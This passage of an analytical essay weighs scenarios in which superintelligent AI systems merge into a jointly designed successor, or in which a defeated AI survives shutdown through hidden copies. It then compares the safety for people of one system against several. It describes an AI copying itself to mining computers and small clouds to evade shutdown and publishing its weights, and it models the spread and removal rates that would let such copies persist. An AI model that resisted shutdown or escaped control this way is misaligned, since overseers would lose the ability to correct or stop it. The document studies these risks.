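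The three systems design their own version of Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. Until it is ready, inspectors shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections that the remaining chips would need for training. They also have to keep undeclared computing power below 5 percent of the total. Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year, and the deal could collapse at any point before then.

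Even the AI systems that design Consensus-1, their joint successor, are not entirely sure that they have built the agreement into its goals. World leaders know far less about how it works, but they accept it as the enforcer of a narrow arms treaty, and many of them lose power as a result. A weak AI system could make the same mistake if it designed a joint successor with a much more capable rival. To avoid this, the weaker system would need enough skill to check the design, though it could have far fewer computers than its rival.

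The details are fictional, so they show how a merger might work, not how likely one is. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty for the benefit of many nations. Both had problems, and the author admits that choosing the current ending may reflect a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, finds the sequence of events a little too fast and optimistic, but says similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. Rival Claude agents actually reached truces in Anthropic's server experiment, though they never had to design a successor.

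A Consensus-1 that ran on most of the world's chips and could stop any challenge would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. A single ruling system could therefore come from a bargain between fairly equal rivals as well as from conquest.

### Copies of the loser keep fighting

A defeated AI system could keep fighting through copies that the winner cannot find. In the AI Futures Project's second scenario, Agent-4 sends itself to cryptocurrency-mining computers and small cloud providers before its makers' Chinese rivals shut it down. It then publishes itself online. By the time the authorities remove it from the main websites, anyone with enough computing power can run it.

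Such copies survive if they spread at least as fast as the winner removes them. Suppose each copy makes one new copy a week, and the winner then finds and deletes a fixed share of the total. If it deletes half, the number of copies stays constant. If it deletes 60 percent, the number falls by a fifth each week, and 1,000 copies shrink to about one in 31 weeks. If it deletes 40 percent, the number grows by a fifth each week until the copies run out of machines.

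This calculation does not include the winner's size. A thousand computers help the winner only if they let it find copies faster, and many copies may be on machines it has no permission to search. In July, OpenAI's staff overlooked one copy of a model on their own computers, which they were fully entitled to search.

The winner might also decide that a complete victory is not worth the effort. Fearon suggests that "sons of the soil" wars last partly because they stay small, so the government gains little by ending them. If surviving copies took 0.1 percent of a leading system's computing power each year, and removing them all would use 5 percent of a year's supply, the leader would need 50 years to recover the computing power it used.

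Here extreme inequality and lasting conflict do occur together, as the original claim predicts. But the fighting would do limited damage, because copies that did serious harm would give the leader a reason to spend more on removing them. People could also make it harder for the copies to survive by securing idle machines and checking what runs on powerful chips. Large AI models need expensive hardware, which is easier to track than the cameras and routers that Mirai infected.

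### Whether one system or several would be safer for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several superintelligent AI systems would probably be safer for people than one, unless the systems fought a persistent war. In their example, each new system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that it is aligned. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned.

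Those aligned systems could speak for people and join coalitions, much as small states gain influence through alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that people would be more likely to survive, but this depends on how much a minority of aligned systems could do. The next table assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others' and that people survive only if at least one aligned system protects them.

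| Systems | Chance that at least one is aligned | People survive if an aligned minority protects them half the time | People survive if it protects them one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 33% | 7% |
| 20 | 88% | 44% | 9% |

A single ruling system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, so people are safer with ten systems only if the aligned minority can protect them more than about 15 percent of the time. That may be difficult when the other systems outnumber it nine to one.

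The systems' alignment might not be independent. If every company used the same training method, and it either worked for all of them or failed for all of them, a 10 percent chance of alignment for each system would mean a 10 percent chance that all were aligned and a 90 percent chance that none were. Having several systems would then add the danger of war without making it more likely that at least one would side with people.

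It also matters whether people care more about surviving or about how much of the future they control. A guaranteed tenth of all resources and a one-in-ten chance of getting everything give the same share on average. The guaranteed tenth is much better for survival, as long as the other systems don't take it away.

The winner of a war between AI systems would not be random either. The AI Futures Project's second scenario lists advantages for both aligned and misaligned systems. Misaligned systems can use harmful methods and act without asking permission. Aligned systems don't need to hide their aims and can expect human help, including access to more computers. If the misaligned systems' advantages mattered more, the chance that a sole survivor was aligned would be below 10 percent, which would strengthen the case for having several systems.

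Having several systems would also let people learn from mistakes. Millidge points out that if the first advanced AI turned out badly, better ones could soon replace it, whereas a bad singleton would leave no second chance. Aligned systems could contain a few dangerous ones, much as societies contain criminals, as long as attacking was not much easier than defending. But competition might weaken alignment over time, because systems that help people would grow more slowly, like the restrained systems in Mohseni's model. Bostrom adds that a good singleton could prevent arms races and this kind of harmful competition.

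Persistent war changes the comparison because its risks accumulate. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that people could become civilian casualties of such a war, and they accept that a single gamble on one system might then be safer. Suppose people would be safe while several AI systems stayed at peace, but a war between them had a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. After about 229 years of war, people's chance of survival would fall to 10 percent, the same as in the gamble on one system. At 10 percent a year, it would take only about 22 years. A few hidden copies stealing computing time would probably pose much less danger than that, and two equal coalitions attacking each other's power stations and data centres could pose much more.
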